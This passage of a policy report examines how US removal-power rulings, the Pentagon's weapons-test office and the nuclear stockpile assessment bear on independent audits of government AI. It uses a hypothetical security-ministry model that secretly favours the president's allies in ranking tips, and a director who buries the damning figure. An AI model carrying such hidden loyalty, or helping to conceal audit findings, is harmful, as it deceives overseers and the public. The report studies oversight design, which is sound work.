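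For 90 years, Congress relied on Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935) to set up commissions for nuclear power, product safety, labour disputes and much else. A five-member AI audit commission with staggered terms and removal only for cause would have fitted this pattern. It would have needed to be a commission because in 2020 the Court refused to allow for-cause removal protection for an agency with a single head.

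### Six votes to three

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the constitutional clause that gives "the executive Power" to a president. He reasoned that a president cannot carry out all the laws alone and so needs subordinates, who use the president's power rather than their own. If the president could not dismiss them, they could use that power against his wishes. Roberts argued that the first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it created the first departments on the assumption that the president could remove their heads.

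The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and judges cases against them, and sues in federal court. Roberts held that all of these are executive tasks, so the FTC's members must be removable at will. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution has no general rule on removal and leaves the question to Congress and the president, who had agreed for well over a century on commissions with removal protection. She also thought the other safeguards would fail without it. By law, no more than three FTC members may belong to one party, but a president can evade this limit by dismissing the members from the other party and leaving their seats empty. When she wrote, the FTC had two members, both Republicans.

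Her dissent repeats a point from 1935, that nobody can count on officials to be independent of someone who can fire them at will. This applies to any auditor. Roberts did not really dispute it. He read the Constitution as meaning that executive officials should not be independent of the president.

### Why the Federal Reserve was different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, keep her post while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025, saying that she might have made false statements on mortgage documents before she joined the central bank. The law allows the removal of governors "for cause". Five justices held that it also entitled Cook to see the evidence and respond before Trump made a final decision, and that he had not given her this chance. Only Roberts and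 Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

The five justices had to explain why Congress could protect a Federal Reserve governor from removal at all, and Roberts relied on history. The First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, answered to private shareholders, and so did 20 of the 25 directors of the Second Bank. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political influence over money would ruin the nation's credit. Roberts held that the Federal Reserve follows in that tradition.

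An AI audit body has no such predecessor, so it could not use the exception, although the reason for the exception also applies to audits. Sotomayor, who joined the majority in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the principle should cover only agencies that influence monetary policy.

In *Cook*, Roberts also wrote that if any alleged misstep were enough for dismissal, a governor would know it and it would weigh on him "as he decided what to say and how to vote". A law that protected an auditor but left "cause" undefined would invite the same kind of search through her past, including old mortgage papers, for a pretext to dismiss her.

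### What the Court left open

Roberts did not define executive power, and he accepted that some public bodies have none. He wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, but "may not foist those agencies upon the President". He cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that may only assist Congress. Clarence Thomas did not join that part of the opinion, so it had five votes.

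An audit body that tests models and publishes the results but cannot halt anything might therefore still qualify for removal protection. Its claim would be stronger if it worked for Congress rather than a cabinet secretary. CAISI's mission includes promoting American AI abroad, which is an executive function even if CAISI never issues an order. Sotomayor's list of commissions that will probably become "purely executive" includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone. In May 2025, before the question was settled for such bodies, Trump dismissed Alvin Brown from the National Transportation Safety Board, whose main work is investigating accidents.

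The ruling also did not settle the position of "inferior officers", who hold limited authority under a presidential appointee. CAISI's director may be one, since the head of NIST supervises the centre. In 1886 the Court let Congress protect such officers from dismissal when a department head appoints them, and in 1988 it upheld protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. *Slaughter* overruled neither decision, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Court's new reasoning raises doubts about whether Congress can still limit these dismissals, and whether a president could remove such an officer directly.

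Before *Slaughter*, the Court described this exception as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A director who only tests and reports fits that description well, so Congress could plausibly forbid the commerce secretary to dismiss her without cause. But a determined president could replace the secretary with someone willing to find a cause. Richard Nixon did something similar in 1973, when he lost his attorney general and deputy attorney general in one evening before a third official agreed to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, and the public saw it happen.

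The director's staff run the tests. The majority did not discuss civil servants like them, but Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's broad language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that the government's logic extended to inferior officers and perhaps to career staff. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, noted that presidents can already weaken the protection of ordinary employees by classifying their jobs as policymaking. A president could easily reclassify an auditor who decides which faults to test for.

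### Blocking a system or keeping the job

Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), Congress cannot avoid the president's removal power by giving the job to an official whom only Congress can remove. A 1985 budget law required the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to calculate spending cuts that the president had to carry out. Congress could remove the comptroller general for stated causes, though it had never done so. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that an official will obey whoever can dismiss him, so Congress would in effect be executing the law through him. The Court struck down the comptroller general's role in the cuts but left him in office.

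The two rulings probably require Congress to choose between an auditor who can block a deployment and one the president cannot dismiss. Suppose Congress wants an auditor to examine the security ministry's model, the hypothetical tip-ranking system that favours the president's allies. If the ministry needs her approval to deploy the model, she probably exercises executive power, and under *Slaughter* the president can dismiss her. If Congress puts her in the GAO, the president cannot dismiss her, but under *Bowsher* she cannot stop the ministry from using the model.

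I doubt a court would exempt this auditor from *Slaughter* on the grounds that the case was about power over private companies and the auditor would restrain only the government. Deciding which tools a ministry may use is part of running the executive branch, and Roberts held that anyone under the president's "general administrative control" must be removable at will.

Calling an office legislative also does not by itself protect it from the president. The president appoints the Librarian of Congress, and in May 2025 Trump dismissed Carla Hayden from the post. Two days later the White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who ran the Library's Copyright Office, just after her office released a draft report on using copyrighted work to train AI. She sued, and in September an appeals court let her return to work while the case continued.

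The comptroller general is more secure, with a single 15-year term and removal only by impeachment or by a joint resolution of Congress for stated causes. The president still appoints each comptroller general, with the Senate's consent. The office has a legal right to agency records and can sue for them, except for records of activities the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The White House can block some other suits by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. A ministry that ranks security tips could probably use one of these exceptions to withhold records.

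Congress can partly make up for the GAO's lack of power to block a model by making the ministry wait. A law could forbid spending on a new model until 60 days after the GAO receives full access to it. The delay would apply whatever the auditors concluded, so they would not decide whether the ministry could go ahead. If they found the 290 unfavourable rankings in 400 pairs, Congress would have time to pass a bill cutting off the money. The president could veto that bill, so the delay is much weaker than a power to refuse approval.

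### Thirty days' notice

Inspectors general have a weaker kind of protection, which can achieve little. A president may remove one for any reason but must give Congress 30 days' written notice. When Trump removed Michael Atkinson, who had handled the Ukraine complaint, he told Congress only that he no longer had the fullest confidence in him, and immediately put him on leave. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring detailed, case-specific reasons for removal and restricting the use of leave and the choice of temporary replacements.

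In January 2025 Trump ignored these rules and dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in one night. He gave Congress no advance notice, and the short dismissal emails cited "changing priorities". Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had plainly broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could send the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

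The notice requirement didn't save the inspectors general's jobs. A court found that the president had acted illegally, but only eight months after he fired them. Cook was also entitled to notice, and she has kept her job for now. Trump needed a good reason to remove her, so a hearing could change the outcome. He had to explain why he was removing the inspectors general, but the reason didn't have to be a good one.

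If a president obeyed it, a 30-day rule would help an auditor more than it helps most officials, because she could use the month to finish and send her report. The law would have to keep her working, with full access, during that time. A future administration might also argue that *Slaughter* forbids even a month's delay, since Roberts wrote that Congress may not "saddle" the president with people he cannot work with.

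### What a statute can still fix

*Slaughter* limits Congress's power to restrict dismissals, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still reorganise agencies, require the Senate to confirm their heads, and set procedures for their work. Congress can also specify much of an audit in law, although each provision has a gap.

| What the law fixes | What it prevents | How an executive could get round it |
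|---|---|---|
| Existence | A secretary closing or replacing the body by order | Leaving posts empty |
| Duties, such as a test for loyalty to office-holders | Dropping the test from the standard | Running a feeble version of it |
| Qualifications of the head | Nominating a loyalist with no expertise | Using an acting head |
| Funding | Moving the money to another programme | Appointing a head who does not spend it |
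| Access to models, instructions and logs | Offering the auditors only a chat window | Claiming a secrecy exception |
| Publication date | Shelving a report without anyone noticing | Publishing late, or publishing very little |

Several of these gaps have already appeared at other agencies. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have experience in emergency management. In May 2025 the administration put David Richardson in charge as an acting official, though he had no background in managing natural disasters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, so it does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. That did not protect it from its own acting head, Russell Vought, who told the Federal Reserve in February 2025 that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

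Publication dates set by law have a somewhat better record. A 1990 law requires a national climate assessment at least every four years. The Bush administration missed the 2004 deadline, environmental groups sued, and in 2007 a judge ordered it to publish the assessment in 2008. The groups could win because the date was in the law and anyone could see that the report was missing. If the law set a similar date for the security ministry's auditors to publish their reports, a missing report would make news, much as a missing monthly jobs report does.

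The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorums, which stop a commission from acting when too few members are present, and supermajority votes, which could give the minority party a say. These rules suit a commission that might do too much, but the danger with an auditor is inaction, and a quorum requirement would make an auditor easier to silence. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lost its quorum and could not decide cases for most of the year. An audit law would do better to require that the staff's test results be published on the due date unless a majority votes publicly to withhold them.

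### Bills for the testing centre

In 2024, committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills to give the American testing centre a legal basis, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, but neither chamber passed one.

Newer proposals to codify or move the centre include the AI Security and Innovation Act and a draft Great American AI Act. Codification would stop a secretary from abolishing the centre by order, but a president could still have the director removed, as happened to Collin Burns, unless the law protected the director as an inferior officer and the courts accepted that. If Congress copied CAISI's present mission into law unchanged, it would make permanent a list that does not mention loyalty to office-holders. If it moved the centre into a security agency, the auditors might gain clearances and better access to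 secret systems, but more of their findings would probably be classified.

The sum in such a bill can also be misleading, because bills of this kind usually only authorise spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money. The centre would still depend on the yearly budget, now $10 million, unless Congress appropriated money for several years at once.

For this report's purposes, the most valuable clauses would be mundane ones that list the office-holders whose allies and critics the auditors must compare, give the auditors access to each agency's standing instructions as well as the supplier's model, name a career deputy to take over if the director leaves, and set a publication date.

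Trump would have to sign any such bill, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto. Gorsuch makes this point about agency powers in general, which Congress gave away by simple majority and may need a supermajority to get back. One party rarely holds two-thirds of both chambers. Supporters could instead attach the clauses to a bill the president needs, as Congress did in 2022 when it put inspector general reforms in the annual defence act.

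### The case for presidential control

The argument for *Slaughter* would hold under any president, though many people read the decision only as a gift to Trump. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, writes that the old system produced officials who could set policy and bring cases affecting millions of people "with no meaningful check on their power". Voters had not chosen these officials and could not remove them. Roberts adds that insulating officials from the president tends to make them more dependent on Congress, so it does not insulate them from politics.

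Humphrey is a good example. According to Gorsuch, he seems to have got his post more for loyalty to the Republican Party than for expertise, and he had close ties to a lumber industry that the FTC had investigated. After the country voted for Roosevelt and the New Deal, the Court ruled that Roosevelt had no right to replace Humphrey with someone more sympathetic.

The case against removal protection is even stronger for AI auditors. A president could fill an audit commission with loyalists on 14-year terms, who then approve systems that secretly favour his faction. If he lost the next election, his successor might suspect the systems, but the commissioners could insist that the systems were sound and call her proposed replacements disloyal. With removal protection, she could not dismiss the commissioners without proving misconduct, and the proof would be inside models that they control. Under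 *Slaughter*, she could replace them on her first day. Removal protection keeps auditors in their jobs whether or not they are honest, and nobody can guarantee that honest ones will be appointed.

This argument depends on the faction leaving office. If loyal AI helped an incumbent group stay in power unlawfully, the successor who was supposed to clean up might never take office. The argument also depends on voters knowing what to blame a president for. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton, who thought that a single executive gave the people two safeguards, the pressure of public opinion and the chance to discover "the misconduct of the persons they trust". An audit that a president can suppress provides neither safeguard. Someone who fully accepts the majority's theory could therefore still want Congress to set the publication date. They could even want it more, because the public can hold a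 president accountable for dismissing an auditor only if it can find out what she was working on.

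## The Pentagon's test director and reports to Congress

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether new American weapons work when ordinary troops use them. The director is part of the executive, but since 1983 Congress has required the director to report to it directly. The president can dismiss the director for any reason, so the office's independence rests on its access to data and its reporting line to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the removal of most of the office's civilian staff, which he could do without changing either of those legal protections.

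### Why Congress created the post

Before 1983 the armed services themselves tested the weapons they wanted to buy. The M16 rifle malfunctioned in combat in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did badly in tests while the Army was trying to field it. Members of Congress also thought they were not getting the information they needed to oversee weapons programmes (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The Senate backed the test director's new office by 91 votes to 5, as Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, reminded Hegseth in a letter released in August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

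Congress added live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). In these tests, testers shoot at a vehicle to see whether its crew would survive.

*Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, sets out the director's powers. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, "solely on the basis of fitness", and must give both chambers of Congress his reasons if he removes her. She may see all Defense Department records she considers necessary and send observers to any operational test. She can take her views to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval.

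By 31 January each year, the director must send a report to the secretary of defense and Congress at the same time. If she restricts the report, she must also give Congress an unrestricted version. The heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force may comment on a draft, but the director sets the deadline for comments and can issue the report without them. In 2016 Congress set the reporting requirement to expire in 2021, then extended it twice before making it permanent.

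### Before full-rate production

A major weapon usually starts with low-rate production, a small run that supplies units for testing. The U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* bars the Pentagon from buying the weapon in quantity until troops have tested it in realistic conditions. Before the test, the director must approve the plan in writing, including the adequacy of its budget. A computer simulation alone does not count as a test, and the manufacturer's employees generally may not take part.

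The director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The congressional defence committees must receive the report "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the defence secretary did, though the secretary may attach comments. The Pentagon cannot make a final decision on full-rate production until the committees have the report.

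The secretary can order a weapon in large numbers even after reading in the report that it failed, as long as Congress has been able to read the report too.

This arrangement would have helped with the security ministry's model. The audit body's director moved the worst result, 290 unfavourable rankings in 400 pairs, to an annex, and Congress would have received that annex. But the rule protects only the report the director submits, so she could still have deleted the figure from her draft.

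The test director's standard would also need to change, because a military robot that obeyed the president's unlawful orders might well be effective and suitable for combat. The director may add other information about a system's capabilities, but nothing requires her to test whom it obeys. Her right to records in the Defense Department might not cover training data that a supplier keeps on its own computers.

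### The Sergeant York and the Predator

The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was one of the office's first cases. The Army wanted it to protect tanks from helicopters and other aircraft, but after tests in 1985 the director reported that it did not protect them adequately. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it. He could have continued the programme despite the report, but members of Congress were already attacking it, and the report would have made continuing hard to defend.

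In October 2001 the office found the Predator drone neither operationally effective nor suitable, partly because it performed poorly in bad weather and had trouble locating targets precisely. The Air Force kept flying and buying Predators, and Congress, which also had the report, kept funding them. Commanders in Afghanistan came to rely on the drones. In hindsight the Air Force's decision was reasonable, because a flawed drone was more useful to those commanders than none.

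### The cuts of May 2025

Hegseth ordered the reduction on 27 May 2025 in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The office would keep 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and the change would save more than $300 million a year. He put its senior civilian leaders on leave, ended its contractor support within seven days and named a Navy testing official, Carroll Quade, as acting head. Because the office had no Senate-confirmed director at the time, the president did not have to explain a removal to Congress.

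Congress's own auditors examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| | Before the memo | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts in land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Posts in cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Of the office's 126 posts, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave a lower figure of 82 civilians and 12 military personnel before the cuts. Even by that count, Hegseth ordered the civilian staff cut by more than 60 per cent. The office also lost between 100 and 200 contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025).

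The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose from about two to almost six, then fell to about four after the office regained some posts.

Two programmes attracted particular suspicion. One is the Army's new rifle, whose operational tests the office stopped overseeing, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The other is Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defence system. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Military Times that it was "suspicious" to gut the office before proposing a huge increase in defence spending, and predicted that the system's space-based interceptors would do badly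 in realistic tests. Neither case shows that Hegseth made the cuts to avoid a test. His stated priority is speed, and delays in fielding weapons can also cost lives. In a speech that November he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The Pentagon has given little evidence that the office can still do its job after the cuts. It told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting unit, had taken part in the review. As of May 2026, it had not given Congress a justification for the cuts or the analysis of their effects that Congress had required.

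### What Congress did about it

Warren objected within weeks. She and Norcross wrote again in October 2025, warning that the cuts endangered oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). A Senate committee asked the GAO to investigate. In December, Congress used the annual defence act to tell the secretary to request enough money for the director to do her job. It also barred him from shrinking seven testing programmes before October 2027 unless he sent Congress a plan and waited 30 days. Another clause required the director to assess part of the homeland missile-defence system.

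The same act weakened the director's control over software tests. It created an alternative process for new software programmes, which would seem to include most new military AI, and for other programmes that the secretary designates. These programmes are exempt from the operational test that other major weapons must complete before full-rate production. The director can see all the raw test data for the programmes she oversees and must summarise the risks in her annual report, but she can no longer insist on approving a test plan first.

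Continuous testing makes sense for AI because a supplier may replace a model several times a year, so a single test would soon be out of date. But the secretary can also waive other test documents that he considers inconsistent with the faster process, and he might include the separate report on each weapon. Congress would then lose the rule that makes the Pentagon wait, just as AI systems were becoming more common in the armed forces.

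Lawmakers from both parties have sometimes wanted the office to do less. Under an earlier director, J. Michael Gilmore, the armed services committees were looking for officials who slowed weapons purchases and started with his office, according to Defense Daily's *Gilmore*.

### A report by a smaller staff

The test director must still report every January, however few staff she has. The office's remaining staff told the GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that the office lacked some expertise in electronic warfare. They lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the database. The GAO also found that cuts to secure office space made classified work harder.

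The GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify one that had. Much of its evidence came from interviews with the office's staff, who would benefit from a larger office. But a flaw that nobody had time to look for would not appear in the office's files.

Readers notice a missing report more easily than one based on too little testing. Suppose the security ministry's audit body had to report to the legislature but lost nine of its twelve staff. The other three might test too few pairs of tips to detect favouritism, and truthfully report no clear evidence of it. The legislature would still receive the report on time and in the same form as the minister's copy.

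Section 139 requires the director to have "sufficient" staff but sets no number. A law on AI audits could set a minimum number of posts and require every report to list the tests the auditors wanted to run but could not. The test director's annual report already has to cover waivers of testing requirements, and she may use it to comment on her funding. But a director who owes her job to the secretary's superiors may not want to complain.

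On 30 July 2026 the director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The risk is real, but any serious adversary probably copied the old reports years ago, so the restriction will matter more if it applies to future ones.

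Section 139 requires that Congress receive an unrestricted version of the reports and does not mention the public, though Military Times reports that the Pentagon is legally required to put them online. At her confirmation hearing, Henninger promised Warren that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". She also declined to commit to honouring requests from Congress to oversee particular programmes, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

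### The president's claim to read it first

Presidents of both parties have objected to laws that make their subordinates report directly to Congress. They cite the president's executive power and his constitutional right to recommend to Congress the measures he thinks necessary. They argue that the president loses control over what his branch tells Congress if an official must send her views there before her superiors can review them. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel made this argument in 1982 about a law that required the Federal Aviation Administration to send budget information to Congress and to its superiors at the same time. The reasoning in *Slaughter*, that subordinates exercise the president's power rather than their own, strengthens this objection.

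Officials may also give less candid advice if the president's opponents will read it immediately, and a draft may contain errors or secrets that a superior would catch.

Defenders of direct reporting reply that Congress creates and funds the departments, and needs facts to do either well. In 1789 the first Congress required the treasury secretary to report to either chamber. A test report is also not binding. The president can reject its findings, and the defense secretary can attach comments. Even Chief Justice Roberts accepted in *Slaughter* that some bodies may exist to help Congress with its own work.

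The reply is convincing for test results but weaker for policy advice. Congress can use a factual finding, such as that a model ranked a tip lower in 290 of 400 pairs, while an auditor's private opinion on how the minister should respond is closer to the advice that presidents want to protect. A law could require that only the test results go to Congress, and give superiors a fixed time to comment and mark secrets without changing the numbers. But if the model's flaw is loyalty to the president, even a short review lets him learn what the auditors found before Congress does.

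In 2003 an official in the Bush administration withheld cost figures that Congress had asked for. Richard Foster, the chief actuary for Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, estimated that a new drug benefit would cost well over $500 billion in ten years, about $100 billion more than Congress had been told. His superior, Thomas Scully, ordered him not to share his figures and, according to Foster, threatened to fire him. Congress narrowly passed the bill and learned of the higher estimate afterwards. The Justice Department defended Scully's authority to withhold the figures, but the GAO later concluded that the government had broken the law by paying Scully's salary while he withheld them.

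### What Congress needs to use an audit

Most members of Congress will not have time to study a technical audit, so they need staff with clearances and a secure room to work in. For an AI audit, some of these staff must also be able to judge whether 400 pairs were enough, whether the auditors tested the model with the ministry's instructions in place, and what the auditors could have missed.

Congress once had its own advisers on such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. Forethought proposes bringing it back, placing more technologists in congressional offices through fellowships, and strengthening the GAO's ability to audit AI in national security. It also suggests that agencies log their use of AI and that software automatically alert a court or congressional committee to suspicious behaviour. An automatic alert would go out even if a director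 was afraid to report the problem. But if the executive defined what counts as suspicious, it could leave out favouritism towards the president's allies.

The GAO is the best of these options in the short term because it already has auditors with clearances, but its audits can take a long time. Hegseth signed his memo in May 2025, the GAO worked from January to June 2026, and its report on the test office came out 13 months after the cuts began. A ministry could replace its model several times in that period. The executive can also limit who reads the GAO's work. The Straits Times reports that earlier in 2026, defence officials blocked the public release of the GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter by marking it as controlled information.

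A majority must then be willing to act. Warren and Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions in August 2026, but as members of the minority they could not compel him to answer. The Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 could withhold money from a programme until its test report arrives. A Republican Congress passed the staffing rules of December 2025, so party control is not the only thing that matters. Congress could also set a minimum staff size in an annual defence act. The next one was still under negotiation in late November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

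A committee that distrusted an official audit could also question the supplier. But in November 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their government work and to coordinate with it on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. If the committee asked for the training data behind the security ministry's model, the president's staff would probably know about the request before any data arrived.

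## The nuclear stockpile assessment and sign-off by several agencies

Congress requires four officials to write separate judgements on nuclear weapons every year and forbids the cabinet to edit them, whereas a president can silence the Pentagon's test director by replacing one person.

The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. In 1995 President Clinton, who wanted a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, ordered an annual assessment of whether the weapons remained safe and reliable without testing. He said he would be prepared to leave the treaty if the secretaries of energy and defense told him that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon. The officials doing the assessment therefore had to be able to tell the president something that would damage his own policy. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the halt to testing continued, and Congress wrote the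 assessment into law in 2002, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007). The law was section 2525 of Title 50 until December 2025, when Congress moved it to Title 10.

### What the four officials must judge

The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* requires yearly stockpile assessments from the heads of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, who plans for the use of the weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and each assesses its own weapon types. Sandia is mainly responsible for the non-nuclear parts of the warheads.

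The laboratory directors judge whether each weapon type is safe, reliable and able to perform as designed. To judge performance, Los Alamos and Livermore estimate how far each critical feature is from the point of failure and how uncertain that estimate is. If the margin is 10 units, an uncertainty of 3 is reassuring, but with an uncertainty of 12 the feature might already have failed. The commander also judges military effectiveness and must discuss what could replace any weapon found deficient.

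All four must state whether any underground test is necessary, which tests would be useful but not necessary, and whether the country is ready to carry them out. They must also disclose anything that hampers their ability to judge. Because the questions are fixed, a director who thinks a test is necessary can conceal that view only by writing a false answer.

Each laboratory must have a "red team" that includes experts from the other two laboratories and challenges the director's assessment. GAO found that red teams could interview employees without telling managers in advance, but had no budget of their own and could not run experiments.

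Since 2009 the law has also allowed "dual validation teams" from the rival design laboratory. They can see all the test data and must do their own calculations and experiments. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes four Livermore teams that assessed Los Alamos's B61 bomb and W76, W78 and W88 warheads. Livermore competes with Los Alamos for design work, so its scientists have some reason to look hard for faults. But the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the laboratories, decides whether to set up these teams.

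### From the laboratory to Congress

The cycle takes about 14 months. The earlier dates below are those Shalles gives for Los Alamos, and the law sets the deadlines from December onwards.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | NNSA sends the laboratory its instructions |
| February | The director sets up the red team |
| March to July | Staff write three drafts on each weapon; other laboratories, NNSA and the military comment on the second |
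| June | Strategic Command's advisers, mostly retired weapons experts, question everyone involved at a meeting |
| August | The red team reports to the director, and Livermore's teams brief him |
| 30 September | The director signs his letter |
| 1 December | Legal deadline for all four officials' reports |
| 1 February | The secretaries of energy and defense send the reports to the president |
| 15 March | The president sends them to Congress |
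| 30 March | If he has not, the four officials brief the congressional defence committees |

The secretaries must give the president each report "without change", though they may attach comments and their own conclusions. The president must then forward what he received, with any comments he has. In 2013 Congress added the 30 March briefing, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, so a president can no longer keep the committees uninformed just by doing nothing. But the law sets no penalty for missing the earlier deadline, and the committees do not get the documents from a briefing.

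The protection also covers only what the four officials sign. The red team reports to the laboratory director, who need only give the president and Congress a "concise summary" and discussion of its findings. The same applies to the dual validation teams. A director could therefore play down his own experts' objections in a letter that nobody above him may alter, much as the audit body's director moved the figure of 290 to an annex.

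### What is known of their disagreements

The reports must go to the president and Congress only in classified form, so the public knows little about how often the signers disagree. GAO disclosed two disagreements from the 2005 cycle. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and the laboratory directors disagreed with the commander about the long-term need for nuclear tests. GAO did not say who took which side.

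Both disagreements appeared in an executive summary by the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. Officials at three levels had to agree on its text, which took more than five months. Some NNSA and laboratory officials doubted that the summary was worth the time, but congressional staff found it useful for comparing conclusions from year to year. A consensus document can help busy readers if the separate letters accompany it. If it replaced them, readers would have to trust the people who negotiated it to mention every dispute.

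Officials have also acknowledged and accepted some faults in the weapons. GAO later published NNSA's count of 60 exceptions and 30 limitations affecting nuclear weapons, including 30 exceptions that concerned safety. Officials said none was serious enough to warrant withdrawing a weapon.

These cases are modest evidence that the procedure preserves disagreement. They don't show that it would still do so under a president who wanted a fault hidden for his own benefit, because a president normally gains from learning that a warhead might fail.

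### Separate letters about an AI model

Suppose a legislature adapted this procedure for the security ministry's tip-ranking model. Three teams would test the model, one each from the twelve-person audit body, a national laboratory and the legislature's audit office. Each team would receive the model with the minister's standing instruction, the training records and the logs. The teams would compare digital fingerprints to check that they had the same copy of the model, and each would write its own 400 pairs of tips.

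The nuclear laboratories comment on one another's drafts, which catches mistakes but also lets one laboratory's opinion influence the rest. The AI teams could avoid this by depositing their first results with the legislature before they see anyone else's. They could then compare results and revise their findings, explaining each change. A later director could not erase results deposited under a predecessor.

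Suppose the audit body finds that the model ranks the tip about the president's ally lower in 290 pairs, the laboratory finds 284, and the legislature's office finds 207, close to the 200 expected by chance. A merged report might call the evidence mixed. With three separate letters, a legislator could ask why the third result was so different, and might learn that the legislature's team had described the allies by job title while the others had used their names. That would suggest the model favours particular people, which is more useful to know than the average of the three results.

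Every letter would have to answer the same questions:

- Does the model treat the allies and critics of listed office-holders differently?
- Does it carry out unlawful orders?
- Which further tests would be useful?
- What did the ministry withhold?

The heads of the three bodies would each sign a letter and attach the team's full report, which would close the gap in the nuclear law. The minister could add comments but not change the text. The letters should go to the legislature and the president at the same time, because the nuclear timetable gives the president the findings six weeks before the legislature. If the letters did not arrive, the signers would have to brief the committee themselves.

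A 14-month cycle would be too slow for a model that the supplier replaces several times a year. Officials told GAO that even for nuclear weapons they would report an urgent need for a test immediately, outside the annual process. An older version of the U.S. Code's *Reports on critical difficulties at nuclear weapons laboratories* gave an official ten days to pass such a report to the congressional defence committees, both secretaries and the president. An AI law could set the same limit for reporting a finding of favouritism and require new tests after each major change to the model.

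The president can keep a warhead in service after reading four critical letters, because the nuclear letters are not vetoes. A warhead remains certified until it is retired or someone formally withdraws the certification. A legislature that wants to stop a ministry from deploying a model would have to add a rule requiring all three heads to approve the deployment.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

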